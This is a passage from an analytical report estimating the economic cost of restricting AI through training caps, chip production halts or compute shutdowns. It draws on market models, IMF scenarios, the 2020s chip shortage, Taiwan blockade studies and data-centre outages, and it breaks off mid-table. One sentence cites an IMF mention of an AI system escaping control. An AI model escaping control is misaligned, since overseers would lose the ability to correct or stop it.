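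Investors then revise their forecasts of growth and interest rates, and share prices fall. The investor assumed that markets would overreact at first, as frightened shareholders sold and lenders demanded repayment from people who had borrowed to buy shares. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 27.8 per cent at once and is still down 17.6 per cent after a year.

| Group of companies | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
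|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Leading AI developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Makers of AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year, partly because a pause keeps interest rates lower. Rates rise to about 7 per cent in 2029 with a pause, instead of 11 per cent without one, and lower rates make these companies' future profits more valuable. AI companies recover much less.

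The investor tested six assumptions by changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Fall at the low setting | Central fall | Fall at the high setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Growth of compute without limits | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
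| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Amount of easy progress still to come | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

Setting the first two assumptions low together reduces the fall to 18.9 per cent, and setting both high raises it to 35.9 per cent. The length of the pause hardly matters because progress is slower afterwards, which turns a two-year interruption into a delay of more than five years. With the pause, AI companies' revenue reaches $26 trillion in 2040, a level it would otherwise have passed in 2035.

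The fall in share prices depends heavily on how long investors expect AI profits to be delayed. If they discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, a two-year delay lowers the value of those profits by 17 per cent. A delay of five and a half years lowers it by 41 per cent, close to the model's immediate fall of 43 per cent for the four groups of AI companies together. If investors expected AI to resume at full speed after two years, and AI companies lost only 17 per cent, the S&P 500 would fall by about 9 per cent before any panic selling.

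None of the six tests covers the case in which investors expect growth like today's. The model assumes that without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040. AI companies' revenue would grow from $570 billion in 2026 to $200 trillion in 2040. If the world economy kept growing at 3 per cent a year, its entire output in 2040 would be only about $180 trillion, so the revenue forecast makes sense only if growth accelerates enormously.

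The 30 per cent was the investor's guess at what markets would believe in 2028, and the investor thought growth could be even faster. Markets may well become that optimistic, given how fast AI is advancing, but they would also have to expect interest rates that the United States has not seen since the 1980s. If markets were less optimistic, a pause would take away less, because AI companies would make up less than the assumed half of the S&P 500 and more of their value would come from existing businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

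The model's figure of $840 trillion for the "implied" loss of value for AI companies is clearly wrong, because those companies are worth only $37 trillion to begin with and the market as a whole loses $20 trillion. The figure is 7.5 times the model's $112 trillion estimate of the present value of lost AI revenue. Investors use such multiples to estimate a company's value from one year's revenue, so applying one to many years of revenue counts future revenue twice. The $112 trillion is consistent with a $20 trillion market fall if companies would have kept about 18 cents of each dollar as profit. The error does not affect the percentages in the tables, but it makes the $840 trillion unusable as an estimate of the cost of a pause.

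### Official scenarios for an AI bust

Official forecasters have studied what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI, which is the closest they have come to studying a ban. In one scenario in the IMF's January update, AI shares fall moderately, credit becomes more expensive, and world growth in 2026 is 0.4 percentage points lower than in the main forecast. If technology investment also fell sharply, companies would be left with equipment they could not use, and moving money and workers to other industries would be costly.

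In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that investment could fall even if AI did make companies more productive, because competition might keep AI's profits low. The October edition of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published after a period of record spending, includes a much worse bust scenario, which the IMF stressed was not a forecast. In that scenario, world growth in 2028 falls by up to 1.3 percentage points, according to ifeng's account. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. If growth would otherwise be close to the 3.4 per cent that the IMF expects for 2027, the world economy would still grow by about 2 per cent.

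AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reported that experts and policymakers at the IMF's October meetings saw AI as a key driver of growth and faltering investment as a danger. Among the central bankers there, Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, expected AI to increase what the economy can produce, though perhaps with setbacks on the way, while Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada said the transition could be disruptive.

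A fall in share prices would reduce output mainly by making American households poorer. Their spending is nearly a fifth of world output and is comparatively sensitive to share prices (S&P Global, 2025). If the whole US market fell by 27.8 per cent from its level in the IMF's January figures, shareholders would lose about $20 trillion. If American households own four-fifths of the shares and cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose, their spending would fall by $480 billion, or 1.5 per cent of US output. On the same assumptions, a 9 per cent fall in share prices would reduce spending by about 0.5 per cent of US output. Households would probably make these cuts over a year or two.

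### How a ban would differ from a bust

In a bust, AI services stay legal and become cheaper. When dot-com companies went bankrupt, other firms bought their equipment at low prices and used it. Under an AI-compute shutdown, nobody could reuse the chips this way because running them would be illegal. Under a production halt, prices would rise because customers would compete for a fixed number of chips. Cloud companies could charge more for the chips they owned, while chipmakers would lose their best customers.

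After a bust, a company still owes what it promised to pay until it goes bankrupt, but a new law can release it, because courts do not normally enforce a contract that has become illegal to perform. A shutdown might therefore free Anthropic from much of its $895 billion in commitments, but the companies that had built data centres to serve it would lose the income they meant to use to repay their lenders.

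Governments choose when a ban starts, so they have a chance to prepare banks and arrange emergency lending. But a long notice period also gives companies time to react. They would cancel orders as soon as they thought an agreement on a training cap or a shutdown was likely. If they expected a production halt instead, they would rush to buy every chip they could, so investment would rise first and then collapse, and the extra chips would make the halt less effective.

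Governments would probably act only after something had frightened them, and the same event might already have frightened investors. The IMF noted in October that an AI system escaping control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could undermine confidence in the technology. A ban after such an event would shock investors less than one imposed in calm conditions. If AI shares had already fallen by a third, for example, the ban would cause only part of the total loss.

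### Where the money and workers would go

A reader of the investor's model objected that it seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy. A fall in share prices means that investors expect lower profits or value those profits less, but it does not in itself close factories. Investors who sell AI shares can put the proceeds into other companies within days, and the model's results for companies outside AI reflect something like this. The reader thought that the wider economy adjusts in the same way but more slowly, and that the lasting effects come mainly through productivity.

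This is a good reason not to treat a $20 trillion market fall as $20 trillion of lost output. It is a weaker guide to the first year, because shareholders can switch companies in a day, but a builder needs planning permission and customers before starting new homes.

Electricians and construction workers could move to other industries most easily. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) describes a US economy in which AI-related industries grow quickly while manufacturing and other construction lag. The lagging industries should have room for these workers, and they also gain most from lower interest rates. Chip engineers would have fewer options. Memory makers could switch some capacity from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory, but a half-finished data centre full of heavy-duty cooling equipment has few other uses.

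The dot-com bust suggests that most of the adjustment to a shutdown would take two or three years. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. US output still grew by about 1 per cent in 2001, but unemployment rose from around 4 per cent to a peak of 6.3 per cent in the middle of 2003. By then the Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate from 6.5 per cent to 1 per cent, which helped to start a housing boom.

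An adjustment in the late 2020s could be harder. Shares are worth far more relative to output than they were in 2001, so households would lose more. Central banks might also hesitate to cut interest rates as far, because the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 per cent in 2026, with oil averaging $96 a barrel. But a halt to AI investment would itself reduce inflation by relieving pressure on chip supply. In another of the IMF's October scenarios, AI succeeds but chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, and the shortages push up prices and interest rates.

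### Cheaper power and less pollution

Furman's offsets would include cheaper electricity. American data centres of all kinds used about 250 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 5 to 6 per cent of the country's generation, according to *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026). Planned sites would add another 210. A ban would cancel many of them, so utilities would need to build fewer power stations and lines. Phone and laptop makers should also pay less for memory, because they would no longer compete with AI companies for it.

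Muller also estimated the environmental damage. Muller multiplied the electricity use of about 2,800 data centres by the average pollution from power stations in each region, then used a model of air quality and health to estimate how many people die early from breathing fine particles. The estimate counts each early death as about $10 million of damage and each tonne of carbon dioxide as $190. The total is $25 billion a year, with about 80 per cent from greenhouse gases. It falls to $10 billion if a tonne of carbon dioxide does only $50 of damage, and rises to $33 billion if data centres run closer to full capacity.

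Only part of this damage comes from AI. Muller assumed that AI uses 15 per cent of data centres' electricity, which gives $3.7 billion of damage. On the same data, cryptocurrency mines use 20 per cent of the electricity and cause a quarter of the damage. The 15 per cent came from a 2025 report and now looks too low. The New Carlisle data centre draws 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, three-quarters of them American. If the American ones drew power at New Carlisle's rate all year, they would use about 155 terawatt-hours, four times Muller's figure for AI, and cause about $15 billion of damage. Newer chips use less power for the same work and few chips run constantly, so the true damage is probably between the two estimates.

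Even $15 billion is only about 2 per cent of the four companies' investment in 2026. Muller reached a similar conclusion by comparing the $3.7 billion in damage with what AI might add to US output. The damage would offset 2.4 per cent of the gain if AI raises output by half a per cent, and about 12 per cent if AI raises it by a tenth of a per cent. A shutdown would make the air cleaner, but governments could get much of that benefit more cheaply by making data centres use clean power.

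### Why a shutdown would cost more than a training cap

The investor's pause works much like a training cap. Companies stop most training but keep running their models, so most customers would notice little in the first year except that their chatbots had stopped improving. Cheaper computing encourages people to use the models more, and AI companies' revenue falls by only 2 per cent in 2028, from $930 billion to $911 billion, instead of rising to $1.5 trillion. It then grows by a third in 2029.

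A training cap would affect chipmakers immediately, because their sales depend on how fast demand for computing grows. Cloud companies that need 60 per cent more chips each year place huge orders, but if training stopped and freed enough chips to serve a year's new customers, they might need almost no new ones until demand for inference caught up. The cap could therefore interrupt investment nearly as sharply as a production halt, though for a shorter time. The effect would be smaller if chips were so scarce that customers quickly took up the spare ones, or if developers used them for experiments below the cap.

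| | Training cap | AI-chip production halt | AI-compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI services | Continue, and may get cheaper | Continue, and get dearer as demand grows | Stop |
| Orders for new AI chips | Fall until demand for inference catches up | Stop | Stop |
| Value of installed chips | Falls at first | Rises | Falls to almost nothing |

A shutdown would also take AI away from the people who use it. If the 16 per cent of American employees who use AI every day get 5 per cent more done because of it, and nobody else benefits, losing AI would reduce US output by 0.8 per cent. If they get 10 per cent more done, the loss would be 1.6 per cent. Software companies would suffer most, since many now rely on AI to write and maintain their code. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which adverts people see, so a strict shutdown would reduce their advertising income, which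 pays for everything else they do.

Owners would also have to write off their hardware. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 each, including the buildings, they represent about $750 billion of investment. That money is already spent, so writing it off would not directly reduce output, but it could ruin companies that had borrowed to buy chips and could hurt their lenders.

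Rough estimates for the United States suggest that a shutdown would reduce output by a total of 3.4 per cent, compared with expected growth of 2.3 per cent in 2027. Lost investment would account for about 1.1 percentage points, lost services for 0.8, and lower household spending for 1.5 if shares fell as far as in the investor's model. Some of the loss would come later, and lower interest rates would offset part of it, but shares would probably fall further than in a pause that left AI services running. For a training cap, the same method gives a loss of about 1 per cent if share prices fall by 9 per cent and half of investment stops, which would mean a year of slow growth. If share prices fall by 27.8 per cent and all of that investment stops, the loss is about 2.6 per cent, which would mean a mild recession.

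## What would it cost to stop all advanced chipmaking or ordinary data centres?

Stopping all advanced chipmaking would probably cost the world 3 or 4 per cent of its output in the first year, and perhaps 10 per cent if the halt also covered older chips. Nobody has a credible estimate for closing ordinary data centres, which banks, hospitals and governments depend on. No country has tried either, so the evidence comes from the chip shortage of the early 2020s, models of a conflict over Taiwan, and data-centre failures. A ban on AI chips alone would avoid most of this damage if governments could keep AI chips separate from the rest.

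### What runs on ordinary chips

Nearly every new phone, computer and car contains chips, as do the servers behind the internet, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing*. Medical devices and telecoms equipment also contain them, according to AmCham Taiwan's *The Vast and Vulnerable Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022). Industries that build chips into their products account for 5.3 per cent of world output, or almost $6 trillion a year, according to a Bloomberg Economics study in Insurance Journal (2026). The OECD working paper *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* found that the dependent industry in most of Asia is mainly electronics, while carmakers and machinery makers matter much more in the United States and most of Europe.

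The cost of a general chip halt depends largely on what counts as advanced. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. A halt on only the newest processes would stop production of today's phones, computers and servers, but not of most car chips, which come from processes of 28 nanometres or larger. A halt at 28 nanometres, the line in the 2025 draft agreement, would affect many more products. It would also involve many more factories, since the ten largest manufacturers have only about half of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to the OECD.

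None of the main proposals would close ordinary data centres. But a general halt to chipmaking would gradually shrink them, because owners could not replace servers that wore out.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

When the pandemic began, carmakers cancelled chip orders, and chipmakers sold the capacity to companies making laptops and games consoles. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected. By 2021 demand for chips was as much as 17 per cent higher than in 2019, according to the Department of Commerce. Factories shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips that year, according to EMSNow's *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021*, but demand grew faster.

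In a government survey of 150 companies, manufacturers' typical stock of chips had fallen from about 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2022). The wait for a new order grew from three or four months to a year or longer.

S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) compared carmakers' announcements of lost production with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. It put the loss at more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The total of 13 million is about 15 per cent of what the industry built in 2019. The Department of Commerce's figure for 2021 is lower, at 7.7 million. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how many cars the industry would otherwise have made.

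The department also estimates that the shortage cut US output by $240 billion in 2021, or about 1 per cent. It was asking Congress for more than $50 billion in subsidies for chip factories at the time, so it had a reason to prefer high estimates. Plasteurope's *GERMAN ECONOMY* reports an estimate by German researchers that Germany's output would have been 1.2 per cent higher at the end of 2021 without supply bottlenecks, but the chip shortage was only one of these.

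The missing chips were worth far less than the production they stopped. The average car of 2020 contained $500 worth of chips, so a full set for 9.5 million cars would have cost about $4.8 billion. The department cites a Deloitte estimate that carmakers lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021, 44 times that amount. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains that in the short run a factory can't finish a product without every part, even one that costs a few cents, and that building new capacity or redirecting existing capacity takes time. Economic models that leave out this period of adjustment can miss most of the immediate damage.

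Carmakers adjusted by putting scarce chips into their most profitable models and raising prices, so their customers bore much of the cost. Some carmakers earned more than before.

The shortage was milder than a halt would be in one respect, because chip supply was still growing, whereas a halt would cut it to nothing. But it may overstate the cost of a halt, because carmakers mainly lacked older types of chip, which factories could keep making if governments stopped only the newest processes.

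Announcing a halt in advance would give manufacturers time to redesign products around the chips that remained legal, but it would not let everyone build up a stock. Chipmakers would have to produce 50 per cent more than usual to put aside one year's supply during two years of notice, and a new factory takes years to build. Buyers would compete for the available chips, so the shortage would start before the halt. It also would not end as the earlier chip shortage did, when demand for phones and computers weakened after 2022 and some chipmakers switched capacity to cars.

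### Losing Taiwan's chips

According to Bloomberg, Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced processors and about 31 per cent of less advanced ones. Bloomberg modelled what would happen if other countries lost access to Taiwan's chips for a year. It assumed that each industry's output would fall in line with its supply of chips, then used international trade data to estimate the effects on suppliers, such as metalworkers who sell to carmakers. It added estimates for disrupted trade and for panic in financial markets.

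| | Blockade of Taiwan | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | Falls 60% | Falls 75% outside China |
| Output of cars, home electronics and similar goods | Falls 30% | Falls 65% outside China |
| US-China trade | 50% tariffs | Stops |
| Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia | Open | Disrupted |
| World output in the first year | Falls 5.3% | Falls 9.6% |
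| US output | Falls 3.2% | Falls 6.6% |
| Chinese output | Falls 8.9% | Falls 11% |

The war would cost about $10.6 trillion, much of it from the fighting, closed shipping lanes and the end of trade between the two largest economies. A peaceful agreement would cause none of these, so the blockade is a much better guide to what a chip halt would cost.

Bloomberg attributes the blockade's cost mainly to chips and less to trade tensions. In a milder scenario from the same study, the United States and China impose 25 per cent tariffs on each other, American allies impose 5 per cent, and the world loses only 0.2 per cent of its output. The blockade scenario doubles the first tariff and raises the second fivefold, so tariffs might account for up to about 1 percentage point of the 5.3 per cent loss. That leaves roughly 4 points for chips, or somewhat less after allowing for market panic. The split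 can't be exact, because when a chip shortage and lost exports hit the same industry, the model counts only the larger effect.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the cost of a general chip halt. If electronics makes up a third of the industries that use chips directly, a blockade would stop production in those industries worth 2.1 per cent of world output. Effects on their suppliers would roughly double the loss to 4 per cent.

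| What stops | Direct loss of world output | Loss including suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chips (blockade) | 2.1% | 4% |
| All electronics production, if only the newest processes halt | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| All production that uses chips, if every process halts | 5.3% | 10% |

The middle row assumes that carmakers and machinery makers could keep using older chips, and even that loss would wipe out a normal year of world growth. The last row is an upper limit for the first year. It is compatible with Bloomberg's extreme case, in which a war that stopped every chip-dependent industry would cost more than 15 per cent.

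Other models differ widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates on its website Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cost 2.8 per cent of world output in the first year, about half of Bloomberg's estimate. The American chip industry's trade association commissioned a confidential study in 2022. According to a New York Times investigation, carried by The Spokesman-Review and in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, the study found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 per cent, more than three times Bloomberg's US figure for a blockade. Outsiders can't check the study's assumptions, and the association was campaigning for subsidies that year.

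Bloomberg's analysts also estimated that in a war, smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 per cent once shops had sold their stock, and Apple could lose more than 90 per cent of its iPhone sales. Revenue from personal computers would fall by only 30 to 40 per cent, because Intel makes most of their processors and has its own factories. A general chip halt would stop Intel too, so computers would do about as badly as phones.

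All these models cover a single year, after which the blockade ends and factories restart within months. Under a permanent halt, output would fall at once because factories would stop making phones and laptops, but most people would notice little until their old ones broke. Meanwhile, engineers would design products around whatever chips remained legal. If governments still allowed 28-nanometre chips, manufacturers could make something like the iPhone 5s of 2013. Production would partly recover, but the products would be worse. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* similarly concludes that measures to make up for lost Taiwanese chips would probably reduce the output of the United States and its allies for a long time.

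### When data centres fail

On 26 September 2025 a worker was moving lithium-ion batteries at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon when one caught fire. The fire destroyed only one server room, but officials had to shut down everything else in the building. The Korea Times (2025) reported an initial count of 647 failed systems, 436 of which served the public, and the final count was 709.

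People could not use the government's main website or their digital identity cards, and postal deliveries were disrupted. Families had trouble booking cremations. Companies could not use the government's procurement system, and civil servants lost files that had no backup, as The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* reported.

Engineers restored the most important services first. Postal banking and the main website were working again within three days, when only 7 per cent of systems were back (*As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems restored*, The Asia Business Daily). Half were back after 21 days, including 31 of the 40 in the most important category (*Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*, The Asia Business Daily). The last returned after 95 days. The government spent 178 billion won (roughly $120 million) from its reserves on equipment,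 repairs and staff for the recovery, according to South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026) in its plan to prevent a repeat. That sum excludes what the failure cost citizens and businesses.

Some agencies coped well. The disease-control agency lost its reporting system for a month, so it collected cases by telephone and through online forms from Naver and Google. Its totals were within 5 per cent of the official ones. But those forms run on commercial data centres. The government's long-term response to the fire also relies on other data centres. It wants to build 134 backup systems in 2026 for about 306 billion won and move less sensitive data to private cloud companies. If a country closed all its data centres, neither solution would be available.

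The failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 was much shorter and affected far more organisations. According to the Actuarial Review, two automated systems tried to change the same data at once, and computers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find each other. More than 70,000 organisations had problems. They included the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the makers of Ring doorbells (Recamara, *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*). The worst phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes, and a patchier one another seven and a half hours (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025).

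Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million from the outage. Parametrix sells insurance against such failures, but it monitors thousands of online services, so it had direct evidence of what stopped working. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that another firm, CyberCube, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million and thought the lower end more likely.

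According to CU Boulder (2025), some experts put the economic impact much higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is not believable, because the whole US economy produces about $88 billion a day, so even $200 billion would be more than two days of the country's entire output.

In one case, war put data centres themselves out of action for months. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune (2026)). Taxi, delivery and payment apps failed. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because the attack disabled two of the three sites in the Emirates at once.

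Many of those affected were soon working again. The news site EnterpriseAM restored its pages by moving to another Amazon region and recovering missing data from its office computers. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months and advised customers to move elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. This is encouraging for a country that has to close a few data centres, because their users can move to others, which would be impossible if all data centres closed.

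### Why the losses cannot be multiplied up

The Amazon failure may not be a reliable guide to the cost of a year-long shutdown. It caused losses of $500 million to $650 million over about ten hours, or $50 million to $64 million an hour. At that rate, a year's losses would be $430 billion to $560 billion, or 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of US output.

The result could be too high, because people find other ways to do things. Given a few weeks, a shop can change its payment company and a clinic can go back to paper, so the loss per hour from one region would fall over a longer closure.

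The calculation could also be far too low. During a ten-hour failure, customers postpone some purchases, and Parametrix's estimate would not count sales that companies made up the next day. After a month without payments, those customers would have gone elsewhere and some of the companies would be bankrupt. Businesses also get through a short failure on reserves of cash, stock and goodwill, which could run out in a longer one. In the chip shortage, manufacturers with less than five days' supply could not ignore a late delivery the way those with 40 days' supply could.

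The Amazon failure affected one region while the rest of the internet kept working. Closing every region at once would cost much more than the sum of closing each one separately, because customers of a failed data centre usually depend on another to recover. The outages are good evidence of which services would stop and which ones people would miss first, but we can't use them to estimate the cost of losing all data centres.

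### Can governments ban only AI chips?

A ban on only AI chips would avoid almost all the costs above. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that such a ban is feasible. It accepts that some factories make both AI chips and phone chips, but argues that the two are different enough for inspectors to ensure that only permitted chips leave.

It also argues that few people use AI chips for anything else, because Nvidia's sales to data centres grew enormously when the AI boom began and no other use grew at a comparable rate. Those sales did rise from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. If AI accounted for all the growth, it made up at least 87 per cent of the later figure. The rest may still include chips for valuable work, such as weather forecasting.

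Scientists would find it hardest to switch. Frontier, a supercomputer that the US government built for research, contains about 37,000 chips of a type also used to train AI. Under an AI-chip production halt, it could keep running but could not get replacement chips. Under an AI-compute shutdown, it would need an exemption. In principle, manufacturers could design a chip for science alone. Simulations often need very precise arithmetic, while AI can use rough arithmetic, which an H100 does about 15 times faster. A chip without the circuits for rough arithmetic would suit many scientists and be a poor choice for AI. But the market would be small, so each chip would be expensive.

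Graphics cards are a harder case because millions of people own them. They draw the images in video games, and AI chips were developed from them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does AI calculations at roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. About 100 in one building would exceed the 2025 draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and a large gaming café could own that many. But the cards have much less memory than an H100 and no fast connections to each other, so they are poorly suited to training large models.

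Governments have already tried to restrict powerful chips while allowing ordinary ones. In October 2023 the United States stopped exports of the RTX 4090 to China, and two months later Nvidia announced a slightly slower version for Chinese customers. An agreement could set a lower performance limit, though people who play games or edit films would be somewhat worse off. It could not simply forbid circuits designed for AI, because most new phones and laptops contain them.

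The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips starts as the same kind of wafer as the memory in phones and laptops, so closing the factories would stop both. An agreement could instead ban only the finished stacks of high-bandwidth memory. That ban would miss some of Huawei's AI chips, which use slower memory.

Ordinary data centres should be simpler to protect. AI chips usually sit in their own racks, and often in their own buildings, so owners could remove them and leave other servers running. Companies would first have to find out which everyday services, such as web search and fraud checks on card payments, rely on AI chips.

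These difficulties don't make a separate ban impossible, but governments would have to choose between a narrow definition that leaves some useful AI hardware on sale and a broad one that also covers hardware used for games and science. Even a ban using the broad definition would cost far less than a general halt to chipmaking.

### What the factories could make instead

A factory that lost its AI orders could use most of the same machines to make processors for phones, computers and servers. The main problem would be finding enough buyers. Nvidia is on course to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If each of its chips is equivalent to 2.3 H100s and contains two large processors, that is about 20 million processors. At 50 working processors per wafer, they would need 400,000 wafers. Phone processors are much smaller, so each wafer could yield about 500. The same wafers could supply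 200 million phones, about a sixth of the number sold worldwide each year.

Phone makers would not immediately want that many more chips, so prices would fall until customers bought better devices or replaced them sooner. Some factories would run below capacity in the meantime. Carmakers would gain less. According to S&P Global Mobility, their chips often differ from those in phones and have to pass stricter tests. Factories built for the newest processes are also poorly suited to making cheap older chips.

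Memory makers would adapt more easily. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so each wafer they switched to ordinary memory would yield about three times the capacity. But the equipment that stacks memory and joins it to AI processors would have few other uses.

Over a longer period, phone buyers might also be worse off. In 2024 more than half of TSMC's revenue came from high-performance chips, a category that includes AI chips. Without those sales, TSMC would have less money to develop its next processes, which future phones also depend on. Phone makers were the main customers for new processes before the AI boom and could be again, but they would probably have to wait longer for each one.

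## How much future growth would be lost, and is it worth losing?

A recession caused by a restriction would probably end within a few years, but incomes could stay lower for decades. The long-run cost is the difference between what the economy would have produced without the restriction and what it produces under it. That depends on how much growth new AI would have brought and how much people could still gain from the AI they already have. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ more than twentyfold, and hardly anyone has studied how much growth existing models would bring on their own.

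### Forecasts of growth with and without new AI

For the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their jobs. In Agent World it can replace them, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computers. Output (Y) depends on capital (K), technology (A) and labour:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

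Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people. Sytsma tried values of ω from 1 to 10. Agents also do research, which raises A. Growth in Tool World depends on the number of people and how fast they find new ideas. In Agent World, growth provides money for more computers, which run more agents.

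Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, which Sytsma rounds to "nearly four times" in one place and three times in another.

A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's, because (1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 is 2.1. The average ratio is higher because Agent World's economy grows explosively in a few simulations. If nine in ten simulations had a gap of 2.5 points and the tenth had a gap of 16, the average gap would be 3.85 points. Nine of the Agent World economies would end up 1.6 times as large as their Tool World counterparts and the tenth would end up 18 times as large, raising the average ratio to 3.3. The median gap of 2.6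 points better represents a typical simulation and would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large.

The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and the share of output a country invests in compute. Sytsma's range for the number of agents spans a factor of 1,000, which he calls highly speculative, and his range for investment is 0.3 to 10 per cent of output. He also assumes that AI is safe, that it can replace people in any job, and that the change causes no lasting unemployment or unrest. He presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast.

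Neither world matches what would happen under a training cap. Tool World has no AI that works on its own, but under a cap, companies could run as many copies of existing agents as they could find chips for. If those agents could already replace most workers, a cap would reduce Agent World's growth only a little. A production halt would reduce it more, because it would limit the number of agents as well as their ability.

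Others expect much less from AI. Sytsma reports a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Output after ten years would then be only 1 to 1.6 per cent larger than without AI, so a halt could not reduce it by more than that. At the other extreme, the investor's model of a two-year pause assumed that growth would reach 30 per cent a year by 2040.

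So far, the data for 2026 look more like the cautious forecast. The IMF's forecast for US growth is only half a percentage point above growth in Sytsma's economy without AI, and some of that comes from building data centres. Most companies still report no effect of AI on their profits. But this is weak evidence against Agent World, which takes 10 to 15 years to move clearly ahead in most of Sytsma's simulations. Some of the conditions for it are already visible, such as heavy investment in compute and the growing use of AI in AI research.

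### What existing models would still bring

Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much growth the world would lose if frontier training stopped but people could keep improving what they had. In this scenario, anyone can download models as good as today's best. Teams can retrain them each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original compute, write better software around them, run them more efficiently and build new kinds of company. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of the question.

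One critic of a pause compares it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. But the history of electricity also suggests that a pause might sacrifice less growth than this comparison implies. The economic historian Paul David argued that American factories gained most from electric motors only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their work around them. Most US businesses do not yet use AI, so most of the benefit of current models may still be to come. However, electric motors kept improving during those forty years.

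In an online discussion of the electricity comparison, one participant thought growth would rise above 5 per cent a year even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, because companies would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The critic was very sceptical, partly because training robots also takes compute.

Sytsma's results suggest that partial use of AI brings only a small part of the gain. When AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, the economy grew only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they made up 90 per cent or more, annual growth was at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. If current models cannot take over most research, spreading them more widely will not produce growth that fast.

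The 2025 draft agreement would allow much less refinement than Guthmann imagines. A hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifty times the draft's limit on post-training. Companies could still improve the software around the models and reorganise their work. A production halt would make it more expensive to serve new users, and an AI-compute shutdown would end nearly all these benefits.

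### A five-year halt, worked through

Suppose an economy would grow by 4 per cent a year with new AI, and a halt lowers this to 2 per cent for five years. Income that starts at 100 then reaches 110 instead of 122, which is a little over 9 per cent lower. If growth returns to 4 per cent after the halt, income stays about 9 per cent below what it would have been, permanently.

The total cost depends far more on what happens after the halt than on the halt itself. The table adds up each year's loss as a share of that year's income, so losing 10 per cent for ten years counts as one year of income.

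| Growth after the halt | Income gap in year 30 | Total loss over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% for five years, then 4% | None | 0.5 years of income |
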